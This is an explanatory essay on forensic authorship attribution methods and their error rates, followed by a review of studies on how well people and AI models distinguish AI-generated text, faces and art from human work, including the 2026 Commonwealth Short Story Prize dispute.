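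Other experts use stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style. They usually choose the features in advance and have a program count them, whereas a close reader picks new features in each case. Picking features after reading the texts makes the result hard to evaluate. When Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg for a share of Facebook, the linguist Gerald McMenamin compared the disputed emails with Zuckerberg's known writing on 11 features. He found differences on nine and concluded that Zuckerberg had not written the emails. Juola, in *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, comments that it is unclear why McMenamin chose those 11 features and how statistically significant the result is. Stylometry also involves judgement, since somebody has to choose the features, the comparison texts and the algorithm.

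### How Burrows's Delta compares texts

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, one of the most influential stylometric methods. The analyst first chooses the most common words in a collection of texts, typically between 50 and 500, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). Most are function words such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers need these words whatever the topic and rarely notice how often they use them, so the frequencies are hard to disguise.

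The analyst then works out how often each word occurs in each text and standardises the result. Without this step, very common words would swamp the others. The standardised frequency, or z-score, of word *i* in text *D* is

*zᵢ*(*D*) = (*fᵢ*(*D*) − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*

Here *fᵢ*(*D*) is the word's frequency in the text, *μᵢ* is its average frequency across the collection, and *σᵢ* is its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. Burrows used 150 words, and *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains that standardising the frequencies gave all the words equal weight.

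Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text *Q* and those of a candidate's known writing *A*, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative:

Δ(*Q*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*zᵢ*(*Q*) − *zᵢ*(*A*)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. Suppose Avery and Blake are the only people who could have written a disputed letter, and the analyst compares how often three words appear. The table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

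| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed letter | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (+1) | 60 (0) | 68 (+1) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1) | 25 (−1) | 30 (0) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6 (+1) | 6 (+1) | 4 (−1) |

Avery's gaps are 1, 0 and 0, for a Delta of 0.33. Blake's are 0, 1 and 2, for a Delta of 1. The method picks Avery, who has the lower Delta. If the analyst had added up the differences in raw frequency instead, Blake would have come out closer, with a total of 7 to Avery's 8, because Avery's one mismatch is on "the", whose frequency varies a lot anyway.

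*Is Luke the Author* proposes converting a Delta, such as 0.33, into a probability by giving each candidate a weight of *e*^(−*c*Δ) and dividing it by the total for all candidates. The result depends on the constant *c*. If *c* is 1, the probability that Avery wrote the letter is 66%, but if *c* is 5, it is 97%. An analyst who has not checked the constant against texts of known authorship could therefore pick the right person and still be badly overconfident. The method also assumes that one of the candidates wrote the letter, because their probabilities add up to 100%.

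Researchers have since produced many variants of Delta. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested two new ones on English, German, French and Russian literature. One of them consistently did at least as well as the original. They also split each distance into the contributions of individual words, which would help an expert explain a result to a jury.

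### Likelihood ratios

A close match means little if many other people write the same way. The likelihood ratio (LR) takes this into account by comparing how probable the evidence *E* is under two hypotheses:

LR = *p*(*E* | *Hₚ*) / *p*(*E* | *H_d*)

*Hₚ* is the prosecution's hypothesis, for instance that the defendant wrote the letter, and *H_d* is the defence's, that someone else did. Suppose the letter contains an odd spelling that appears in 60% of the defendant's letters and 3% of letters by other people who might have written it. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.03, or 20, so the spelling is 20 times as likely if the defendant wrote the letter as if someone else did. If the spelling appeared in half of the other people's letters, the ratio would be only 1.2, although the letter would resemble the defendant's writing just as closely.

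To work out the probability that the defendant wrote the letter, a juror has to multiply the ratio by the odds she would have given before hearing the linguist. With a ratio of 20, starting odds of 1 to 100 become 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%, while even odds become 20 to 1, or about 95%. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) argues that experts should therefore report only the ratio, because they don't know the juror's starting odds and it isn't their job to decide who is guilty.

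The UK's Forensic Science Regulator set October 2026 as the deadline for the main forensic disciplines to adopt the likelihood-ratio approach. In 2022, Grant wrote that he knew of no reported case in which a linguist had presented a numerical likelihood ratio for a text. Jurors may also struggle with these ratios. In experiments Grant describes, students acting as jurors changed their minds less than the ratios implied they should, and some treated weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence.

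### Error rates by text length and conditions

van Halteren (2019), in *Benchmarking Author Recognition Systems for Forensic Application*, measured how often one program made mistakes as he gave it less text. He used British writing from the 1990s and set the program three tasks. It had to decide which of two texts a sample came from, whether a sample came from a particular text, and whether a particular author had written a sample.

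For the last two tasks he reported the equal error rate. Any verification method needs a cut-off for how similar two texts must be to count as the same author's. A stricter cut-off wrongly rejects more of the author's own writing but wrongly accepts less of other people's. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where these two errors are equally common, and guessing gives about 50%.

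The program did well when it had plenty of text. Van Halteren gave it several 1,000-word samples made up of sentences from throughout a text, and its error rates were 0.06% for choosing between two texts, 1.3% for verifying a text and 7.5% for verifying an author. The next table shows its results with only two known samples and one disputed sample, each a continuous passage. The author test has two results because he ran it twice, with different known samples.

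| Words per sample | Which of two texts? | Is it from this text? | Is it by this author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 10.7% | 16.7%, 17.9% |
| 500 | 10.2% | 15.6% | 20.6%, 20.4% |
| 250 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.1%, 29.5% |
| 125 | 26.6% | 42.2% | 50.9%, 45.2% |

At 125 words, the program verified authors no better than chance. The 26.6% and 42.2% error rates are for the easier task of recognising another passage from the same text, which usually shares its topic and genre as well as its author. Texts in real cases tend to have lengths near the bottom of the table. Grant cites a study of criminal texts that the German federal police examined between 2002 and 2005. The texts averaged 248 words, and most were under 200.

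The program's accuracy could also drop abruptly when it had fewer known samples. In one set of author tests with 125-word samples, its equal error rate with ten known samples was 17% or 19%, depending on the run. With seven, the rate was 41% in one run and 30% in the other. Van Halteren could not explain the drop. An expert who had tested the program with ten samples and then used it in a case with seven would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

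The program's results for individual authors show why verification is harder than choosing between candidates. When the program compared one novel by Iain Banks and one by Mike Ripley with Banks's other books, the two novels scored almost the same. But when it could choose between Banks and Ripley, it assigned both novels correctly. Differences in genre also caused problems. Angela Robertson's known samples were creative prose and literature papers, so several other people's texts looked more like them than her own notes for her nephews and nieces did.

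*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* describes a similar problem when texts differ in topic. The experiment compared Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words, using likelihood ratios based on the 140 most common words and punctuation marks. It scored the ratios with a penalty. Lower penalties are better, and a method that always reported an uninformative ratio of 1 would get a penalty of 1. When one review was about beauty products and the other about films, the average penalty was 0.78. For kitchenware and electronics, which are more similar topics, it was 0.53.

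The researchers then tested the beauty and film pairs again, but set up the method with reviews of kitchenware and electronics. It still separated same-author from different-author pairs about as well as before, but the part of the penalty due to poor calibration rose from 0.04 to 0.55. The total penalty rose to about 1.29, so a court would have been better off without the ratios. Some of the misleading ratios became much stronger, similar to an expert becoming more confident in wrong answers.

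These error rates are for programs. Grant says that experts who judge authorship by reading have rarely published procedures detailed enough for others to test, so their error rate is largely unknown. It is also unknown how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Two failures: cusum and *A Funeral Elegy*

In the early 1990s, British defence lawyers were trying to show that police had inserted sentences into their clients' confessions. A. Q. Morton offered them a method called cusum, short for "cumulative sum". The analyst subtracts the average sentence length from the length of each sentence and keeps a running total of the differences. She does the same with another count, usually the number of two- and three-letter words in each sentence, and plots both totals on one graph. Morton believed the lines would stay together if one person had written the whole text and separate where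 someone else's words began.

The cusum method helped persuade the Court of Appeal in London to overturn Tommy McCrossen's conviction in July 1991. At least five studies published between 1992 and 1994 found that it did not work. Analysts could change the apparent result by drawing the graph differently, and the effect disappeared when researchers replaced visual comparison with statistical tests. Grant reproduces a cusum chart that wrongly shows a second author interrupting at sentences 6 and 17.

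The damage spread to methods unrelated to cusum. By 1998 the Crown Prosecution Service had told prosecutors not to use any linguistic evidence of authorship and to attack it vigorously if the defence did. It narrowed this guidance to cusum while preparing the 2005 prosecution of the terrorist Dhiren Barot, after Grant and his colleague Janet Cotterill warned that the guidance could undermine their own evidence against him.

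Donald Foster, a literature professor at Vassar College, made his best-known mistake when he attributed the poem *A Funeral Elegy* to William Shakespeare. The poem, printed in 1612 and signed "W.S.", mourns a murdered man from Devon named William Peter. In a 1989 book, Foster argued that W.S. might be Shakespeare but did not claim to have proved it. By 1996 he was presenting the attribution as settled, partly because of a database he had built of Shakespeare's rarer words. The New York Times reported the attribution on its front page, and several major American editions of Shakespeare added the poem.

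Other scholars objected, including Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza, whose own computer tests suggested that Shakespeare had not written the poem. In 2002 Gilles Monsarrat showed that the poem closely resembles the work of the playwright John Ford, and Foster publicly conceded. The similarities Foster had found to Shakespeare were good evidence only if they were rare among other poets of the period, and his critics argued that many were not.

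Foster was a credible analyst. In 1996 he had correctly named the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the novel *Primary Colors*, and prosecutors in the Unabomber case hired him to defend the FBI's comparison of the bomber's manifesto with Theodore Kaczynski's letters. But being right about a living journalist did not show that he could identify a Jacobean poet. People also cannot learn much from slow feedback. Klein admitted within months that he had written the novel, but Foster did not learn that he was wrong about the *Elegy* until 13 years after his book.

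### A success: J. K. Rowling as Robert Galbraith

In 2013 the Sunday Times received an anonymous tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel credited to an unknown writer, Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, to investigate. He compared the book with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and crime novels by P. D. James, Val McDermid and Ruth Rendell.

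Juola ran four tests, on word lengths, the 100 most common words, sequences of four characters and sequences of words, and not all of them clearly favoured Rowling. According to his figures, quoted in Mind Hacks' *The mystery of the cuckoos calling* (2013), six of the novel's 11 sections were closest to Rowling by word length and five to James. By common words, four were closest to Rowling and four to McDermid, with the other three split between James and Rendell. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that only Rowling came first or second in every test. The analysis took about half an hour. An Oxford academic independently reached the same conclusion, and Rowling admitted writing the novel when the newspaper asked her.

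If the four tests had been worthless and independent, each of the four novelists would have had a one in two chance of finishing in the top two on any one test, and a one in 16 chance of doing so on all four. Rowling's result is therefore useful support for the earlier tip that she was the author, but it is not proof. Juola calls the case an "open-class problem", meaning that the author could have been someone he had not included. In Scientific American he explained that a complete mismatch could effectively have ruled Rowling out. The case is a success because the newspaper used the analysis as a reason to ask her.

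The tests were not fully independent either, since all four used the same books. Juola also assumes independence in his presentation on error rates. He calculates that if one test is wrong 30% of the time, two independent tests will both be wrong 9% of the time, and three will all be wrong 2.7% of the time. But if an author's change of genre misleads every test in the same way, adding tests barely helps, and in the worst case the error rate stays at 30%.

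### Daubert and the argument over validation

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider how reliable an expert's scientific method is before letting a jury hear the testimony. They should ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the court extended the judge's duty to experts of every kind but said the list of questions was flexible.

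Judges have treated authorship evidence inconsistently. In *United States v. Van Wyk*, the court let an FBI profiler point out similarities between texts but not say who had written them. In *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), the court let a linguist testify that disputed documents probably shared an author with known ones. Selznick finds that courts' use of the Daubert factors did not depend on whether the expert read texts closely or used a computer.

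She thinks it should. Under her proposal, judges would apply the full Daubert test to computational experts and a looser test to those who rely on reading and experience, as they might for an accountant or a builder. This fits the law, but it would require less proof from the experts whose accuracy is least known. She quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solan's remark that intuitive experts are "not provably less reliable" than statistical ones, which may be true, but nobody can prove it either way without testing them.

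In *Who Wrote This?*, Ainsworth and Juola (2019) prioritise testing and error rates, and argue that authorship attribution could be a model for other forensic fields. The main evidence for this comes from PAN, a series of competitions in which research teams run their programs on the same texts, whose authors the organisers know. In 2015 the documents averaged 641 words, and the best program on the English problems scored 0.757 on a measure close to accuracy. Juola thinks close readers could take such tests too, provided they can describe their method and carry it out.

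Grant welcomes the competitions but does not accept that they validate evidence for court. The competition texts differ from those in criminal cases, and most results are a match or a non-match instead of a likelihood ratio. He wants researchers to write down a complete procedure for each common type of case, such as short messages with a few possible authors, and measure the error rate when several experts follow it. In each new case, the analyst would also check that the chosen features tell the actual candidates apart. Van Halteren's error rates changed sharply with small changes in the amount of text, so Grant is probably right that a general score is weak evidence of accuracy in a particular case.

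Grant now believes that he compromised one of his early analyses, in the Barot case in 2004, before he began it. Police had told him that they were holding a high-value terrorist and would have to release the man in 40 hours unless someone could prove that he had written a certain document. Grant recommends that one linguist deal with the police while another, who knows as little as possible about the case, studies the known writing and settles the list of features before seeing the disputed text.

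### AI-assisted writing and the single author

Most authorship methods assume that one person chose the words, which was often doubtful even before language models. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia later used a stylometric analysis to argue that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half the sections of the ruling. In 2020 an appeal court in The Hague found the analysis problematic, partly because several people may draft and revise any section of a judgment.

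AI extends this problem to private letters and emails. A person might have a model polish a message, or correct a draft the model wrote from a few notes. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, warns that model output tends to be grammatically standard and may lack the irregularities that analysts use to tell people apart. Delta could then become less accurate, because it depends on individual differences in word frequency. Models can also disguise a writer's style or imitate someone else's. One study he reviews found that verification programs performed substantially worse on texts a model had rewritten.

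Language models cannot yet imitate writers perfectly, according to the evidence he collects. In his own earlier experiment, GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors remained statistically distinguishable from the authors' own writing. But an analyst needs enough text to make that comparison, and a threatening message may be two lines long.

Mikros recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, which can change a likelihood ratio considerably. In the earlier example, the odd spelling appeared in 60% of the defendant's letters and 3% of other people's, for a ratio of 20. Suppose that if someone else wrote the letter, there is a 10% chance they told a model to imitate the defendant. Suppose also that the model reproduces the spelling as often as the defendant does. The probability of seeing it in someone else's letter is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 8.7%, and the ratio falls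 to about 7. The 10% is a guess, and an expert would usually have no data to replace it with. Drafts and time-stamped files would often be better evidence of who wrote the letter than its style.

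## How well people recognise AI-generated text and images

Teachers, editors and admissions committees now have to judge whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Researchers can easily test how well people do this, because they know which texts a model wrote. In most studies people do little better than guessing, but in a few they are almost always right.

### Conflicting results on text

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen concluded that people could not reliably beat chance, six that they could, and the rest took no clear position.

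Many of the judges were experts looking at material from their own field. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full-length research manuscripts and got the authorship right 54% of the time. Seventeen members of medical school admissions committees scored 56% on applicants' personal statements. Sixty-three university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice.

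Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked five people who often used language models for writing or editing to judge whether each of 300 English non-fiction articles was AI-generated. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and language models wrote the other half with matching titles and subtitles. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one article.

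In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) also found high accuracy, with an average of 87.6%. Their 19 judges were students and researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with language. Each judged texts in their native language, and the study covered nine languages.

Ramos's tally somewhat understates how well people do. Ramos tested whether scores beat chance by counting each judge as one observation, however many items that judge had seen. With 20 judges, average accuracy must then reach about 72% to count as better than chance, and with eight it must reach about 85%. With two judges, even a perfect score isn't enough. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme were 97% and 99% accurate at spotting AI-written personal statements, but this method counts their result as no better than guessing.

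The review also left out some evidence. Ramos screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, and the study by Russell and colleagues is not among the 30 included. But neither problem explains the conflict, because the experts' scores were already low. Average accuracy was 58% on applications, essays and manuscripts, which readers use to judge the author's ability.

### Exposure to AI text

The surgeons were experts in their subject, and the five judges in the study by Russell and colleagues knew how language models write. Because the two groups read different texts, comparing their scores does not show which kind of knowledge matters. Russell's first experiment allows a better comparison because its two groups read the same 60 articles.

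Four of the readers never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, which is little better than guessing. The five frequent users flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% or 4% of the human ones.

Both groups rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5. The frequent users averaged 4.39 and the others 4.03. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show exactly how overconfident the second group was, but an average of 4.03 is hard to reconcile with guessing. The ratings alone would have given an editor little reason to trust one group over the other. Ramos did not collect confidence ratings, so the surgeons' 54% is not evidence of overconfidence.

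Using chatbots probably helps people recognise AI-generated text because they know the chatbot wrote what they are reading. They may see dozens of such examples a day, whereas a surgeon who reviews a manuscript rarely finds out whether a model wrote it. In the handwriting experiment from the 1970s, only the people who had studied labelled specimens did better than chance.

The frequent users had learned which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers relied on misleading cues. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when humans make more.

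One frequent user's mistakes fit this account. This judge relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When the AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge caught 97% of them and mistook no human writers for AI. When they came from Claude, the judge caught 80% and mistook 30% of the human writers for AI. Three other judges who had never used Claude still caught nearly all of its articles, so experience with one model often carries over to another.

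Exposure to AI text may not fully explain these results. Russell's frequent users did editing, copywriting or creative writing, so skill with prose could also have helped them. Wang's judges did well too, although they were researchers rather than professional writers, which supports exposure as the explanation. A better test would compare surgeons who often use chatbots to write with surgeons who never do.

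Practice alone seems to do little to help people recognise AI-generated text. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to judge texts from a set of 500 in ten genres. Accuracy was about 59%, and people improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% as they went on. Immediate feedback on each guess can help more.

### How much selection and voting contributed

Russell and colleagues began with five readers of varied backgrounds, one of whom was nearly perfect at recognising AI-generated text. They then recruited four more people who used language models in similar ways to that reader, and all four did well. If only half of such users had the skill, all four recruits would have it one time in 16. The skill is therefore probably common among people who write with language models every day, but five people are too few to show how common.

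Judges chosen for their high scores can look better than they are, since some will have been lucky. To guard against this, Russell's team tested the same five people on 240 new articles. Across all 300 articles, the average judge caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of 91%.

Taking a majority vote raised accuracy further. If five judges are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong on about two articles in 300. In fact it was wrong on one. These judges worked separately, unlike the art historians who followed Bredius on the *Emmaus*, so their agreement was real evidence.

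Relying on a single judge would have been riskier. One of the five caught 93% of the AI articles in the first three experiments, but only 17% when Russell's team switched to o1-pro, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. When the team also told o1-pro to make its writing seem more human, this judge, who had taken informality as a sign of a human author, caught none. The other four still caught at least 87% of the o1-pro articles, although one of them wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last set as AI-generated.

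### Length, genre and the form of the test

Accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests ranged from perfect to no better than chance. In most tests, the judge saw one human text and one AI text and had to say which was which, but in a few the judge saw only one text.

| Material | What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic dialect tweets | One text | 50.1% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | A pair | 50.7% |
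| Kazakh Wikipedia | A pair | 79.7% |
| Russian academic summaries | One text | 80.0% |
| Hindi news | A pair | 85.2% |
| Chinese student essays | Two texts of any origin | 97.0% |
| English peer reviews | A pair | 99.8% |

Pairs make the task easier because the judge only has to decide which text seems more human. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, a judge who is right 80% of the time on single texts will, with the same skill, be right about 88% of the time on pairs. A teacher with one suspicious essay has no matching human essay to compare it with, so the 87.6% average is too high an estimate for a classroom.

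Formatting may also have helped judges identify some texts. The AI texts often had bullet points and the symbols that chatbots use for bold type and headings, while the human texts tended to be plain blocks. Wang's team suggests that the plain blocks may partly reflect how people collected and converted the human texts. A judge could then score well by spotting formatting that someone trying to disguise AI text would quickly delete.

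Tweets are short, so they give a judge little evidence. The judge of the Arabic tweets recognised only 15% of GPT-4o's tweets in the Levantine dialect and took the rest for human. But longer texts don't help people who don't know what to look for. The surgeons scored 54% on manuscripts of about 2,500 words. Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) describes an online quiz in which the public did somewhat better on short customer reviews. The average score by July 2026 was 9.71 out of 15, or 65%, although people who choose to take such a quiz may be unusually interested in AI.

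The evidence on genre is mixed. Wang's team found Wikipedia articles especially hard to judge, and suggested that models write them well because they have trained on so many. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that factual and highly structured texts were easier to identify than more complex genres. A judge's score on one genre is therefore a poor guide to how they will do on another. Most of Wang's datasets also had only one judge, so an apparent difference between Hindi and Russian may come from the judges rather than the languages.

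### Newer models and better prompts

In Wang's results, stronger models' text was not consistently harder to detect. An Italian judge detected 88% of news articles by a small model, 99.7% by a much larger one and 100% by GPT-4o, which was among the strongest models of its time. On Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to detect than a weaker model.

The instructions to the model made a bigger difference. Wang's judges wrote new prompts that told the models to include specific details, avoid formulaic structures and vary the length and tone. When the same judges took the test again, their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. The judges had to study the models' writing habits to write these prompts, but anyone can now copy the prompts. Tests that use a simple prompt therefore measure how well people detect AI output from careless users.

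Both studies also used models released by early 2025. The cues these judges relied on may no longer work on the models of late 2026, and frequent users may have learned new ones.

### Faces and super-recognisers

Super-recognisers have an exceptional memory for faces and make up 1% to 2% of the population, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Some can recognise a person they met briefly years ago. They should be the group most likely to have a natural advantage in spotting artificial faces.

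Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated people with above-average but not exceptional skill. Each participant saw 200 faces, half real and half AI-generated. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports that the super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the others 50.7%. Some of the others scored higher than some of the super-recognisers.

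The AI faces were unusually symmetrical and average in their proportions. Super-recognisers tended to judge such faces as artificial, apparently unaware of the cue. The other participants tended to assume that older-looking faces were real, which led to mistakes.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), the announcement from the University of New South Wales, quotes Dunn as saying that people were consistently confident even when their performance did not justify it. The announcement doesn't give their average confidence, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can't be calculated from it. The scale also makes that gap hard to define, because a participant who was guessing might reasonably enter 0 but would still be right half the time.

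In the study, super-recognisers were more often correct when they felt highly confident, but the other participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A company that asked ordinary staff to check profile photos therefore could not improve accuracy by acting only on the verdicts the staff felt sure of.

When the researchers simulated groups by combining people's answers, groups of eight super-recognisers were noticeably more accurate than individuals. Groups of ordinary participants were no better than one ordinary participant, because averaging can only uncover knowledge that the individuals have.

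These scores come from a hard test, because the researchers had removed faces with obvious flaws beforehand. Most people could only guess, even though Bitdefender reports that the faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator that dates from about 2020. The scores therefore don't show how well people recognise faces made with the latest technology, and the cue that helped super-recognisers may not work on those faces.

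A larger study, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), also found that super-recognisers did better. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of the fake faces and people with typical skill caught 31%, so both groups called most of the fakes real. A different set of super-recognisers, who had brief training in spotting visual flaws, caught 64%.

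### Artists and AI images

An older study found more skill among experts. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) collected 280 works by human artists and generated 350 images in the same seven styles, such as anime, watercolour and oil painting. They tested members of the public, professional artists and 13 well-known artists whom the team knew to have experience identifying AI images. They also tested automatic detectors, of which Hive, a commercial product, performed best.

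| Judge | Right overall | Human art flagged as AI | AI images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 members of the public | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| 13 expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive | 98% | 0% | 3% |

The expert artists were the most accurate and most confident human group, while the public was the least accurate and least confident. Confidence therefore gave some indication of which group to trust, more so than in Russell's study of text. But the experts still wrongly flagged about one in five human works as AI-generated. If 5% of the entries in an art competition were AI images, more than four in five of the works they flagged would be by human artists.

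The experts could explain these mistakes afterwards. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, they took the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch as a sign of AI, but the human painter had been careless. Their knowledge of materials helped them more often. They noticed, for instance, that a supposed watercolour had white strokes over dark ones, which transparent paint can't produce.

Subject expertise helped here, although it did not help the surgeons much. This is probably because image generators in 2024 still made mistakes that an artist could recognise, such as hair that flowed in two directions. The 13 experts also had experience with AI images, and they did better than professionals without that experience. They missed more images from Adobe Firefly, the newest of the five generators, than from any other.

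Ha and colleagues left out "not sure" answers, which probably raised everyone's score. Each participant judged at most 20 images, so the result for the experts is based on at most 260 judgements.

Hive was clearly better than the experts on ordinary images, but worse at detecting AI images altered with Glaze, a tool that artists use to make small changes to an image so that AI models cannot copy their style. Hive missed 21% of the altered AI images and the experts missed 9%. Other detectors were much worse than Hive even without Glaze. One of them flagged 67% of the human art as AI, so a report that "an AI detector" flagged a picture means little unless it names the detector.

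### How machines compare

In 2025 the five frequent users in Russell's study, voting together, beat every automatic text detector except one from Pangram Labs, which matched them. By the end of 2026, general-purpose chatbots could do the same job.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The models saw one document at a time with short instructions, and had no web access or samples for comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's detector each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none.

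The five frequent users in Russell's study, voting together, also flagged no human articles, but they judged only 150 of them. Individually, each had a false positive rate of at least 1.3%. Even one error in 9,687 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. The researchers had also removed documents whose human authorship they doubted, such as old web pages with AI summaries added later. This was sensible, but the documents people dispute in practice may have less clear origins.

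Desai's team asked separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation of the text. They ran 72 models on a smaller sample of 860 documents. The table shows how often two of the models were right.

| Verdict | All human | AI ideas, human prose | All AI | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
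| Ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 99.3% |
| Ideas, Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6% | 30.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% |

Claude Fable 5.2 almost always recognised a story whose plot came from a model, even when a person had written it in their own words. Gemini 4 Argon usually missed this. Fable was weakest on prose that a person had drafted and a model had then edited or rewritten. This is partly because one of the collections counts a human text as AI prose once a model has changed about 2% of its words, while Pangram's definition requires more editing. Some texts have no correct label until a school or the organisers of a prize decide how much AI help is too much.

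Desai's team has ties to companies whose products it tested. One author, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which gave the project credits for its detector. Another works at Google DeepMind, and Google supported the research. The three people who wrote the 2025 study with the five frequent users also took part. In the main test, Pangram's detector was scored against labels from the public collections, not labels supplied by Pangram.

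Pangram did supply the labels in some other tests. To check that models had not memorised the public collections, the researchers used 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the researchers treated Pangram's verdicts as correct. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human. Some of these flags may be correct, because Pangram could have missed articles by newer models. The test also could not reveal mistakes that Pangram and the models shared.

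The researchers then asked the models to name the human author of a text without a list of candidates, which would be the hardest form of attribution for a forensic linguist. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The conference had never published these reviews, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them. Fable also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by the most active users.

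The models recognised people whose writing probably appeared often in their training data. For the 91 stories by writers it did not know, Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the writers. Content was a large part of the evidence, as well as style. Fable named reviewers 80% of the time when they cited their own work in reviews that journals had published, and 17% of the time when they did not. Longer texts were easier to attribute, as with older statistical methods, and Fable identified the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. For these tests, the team left out published reviews and research papers that Pangram labelled as AI-written.

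Fable was underconfident about authors. On the published texts, its average confidence was 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. When its confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest confidence of the five models in this test but did very poorly.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026, a dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize involved human judges, an AI detector and a chatbot. The prize is for unpublished fiction from across the Commonwealth. According to The Free Press (2026), a team of readers and then a panel of five judges, led by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, and then to five regional winners. At least seven people read each winning story.

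Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the literary magazine Granta published. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes what followed. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, wrote that the story looked entirely AI-generated. People who shared his suspicion ran it through Pangram, an AI detector. Others accused two other winners of using AI. Granta put Nazir's story to Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

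Nazir said that the work was his own and that detectors wrongly flag polished prose. He said that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates his stories and makes few changes at the keyboard.

The judges were assessing quality, so their choice of the story is little evidence about its origin. People are worse at noticing AI when they have no reason to look for it. In one small study in Ramos's review, women who chatted by text with an unknown partner correctly judged whether it was an AI 85% of the time when the researchers had warned them that it might be, and 52% of the time when they had not.

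Much of the public argument was about style. Critics pointed to the story's many dashes, its aphorisms and its repeated use of "not this, but that". Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words and asked how many would be too many. The answer depends on how often human writers use as many, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The right comparison would be with lyrical fiction by Caribbean writers, since models learned their literary mannerisms from human authors. James O'Sullivan, who writes about the statistical study of style, saw several warning signs in the story but said that Nazir may well have written it. He warned that accusations based on style will harm writers whose prose happens to resemble a chatbot's.

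Other critics simply thought the story was bad. That is a separate question, because people wrote overwrought fiction long before language models existed.

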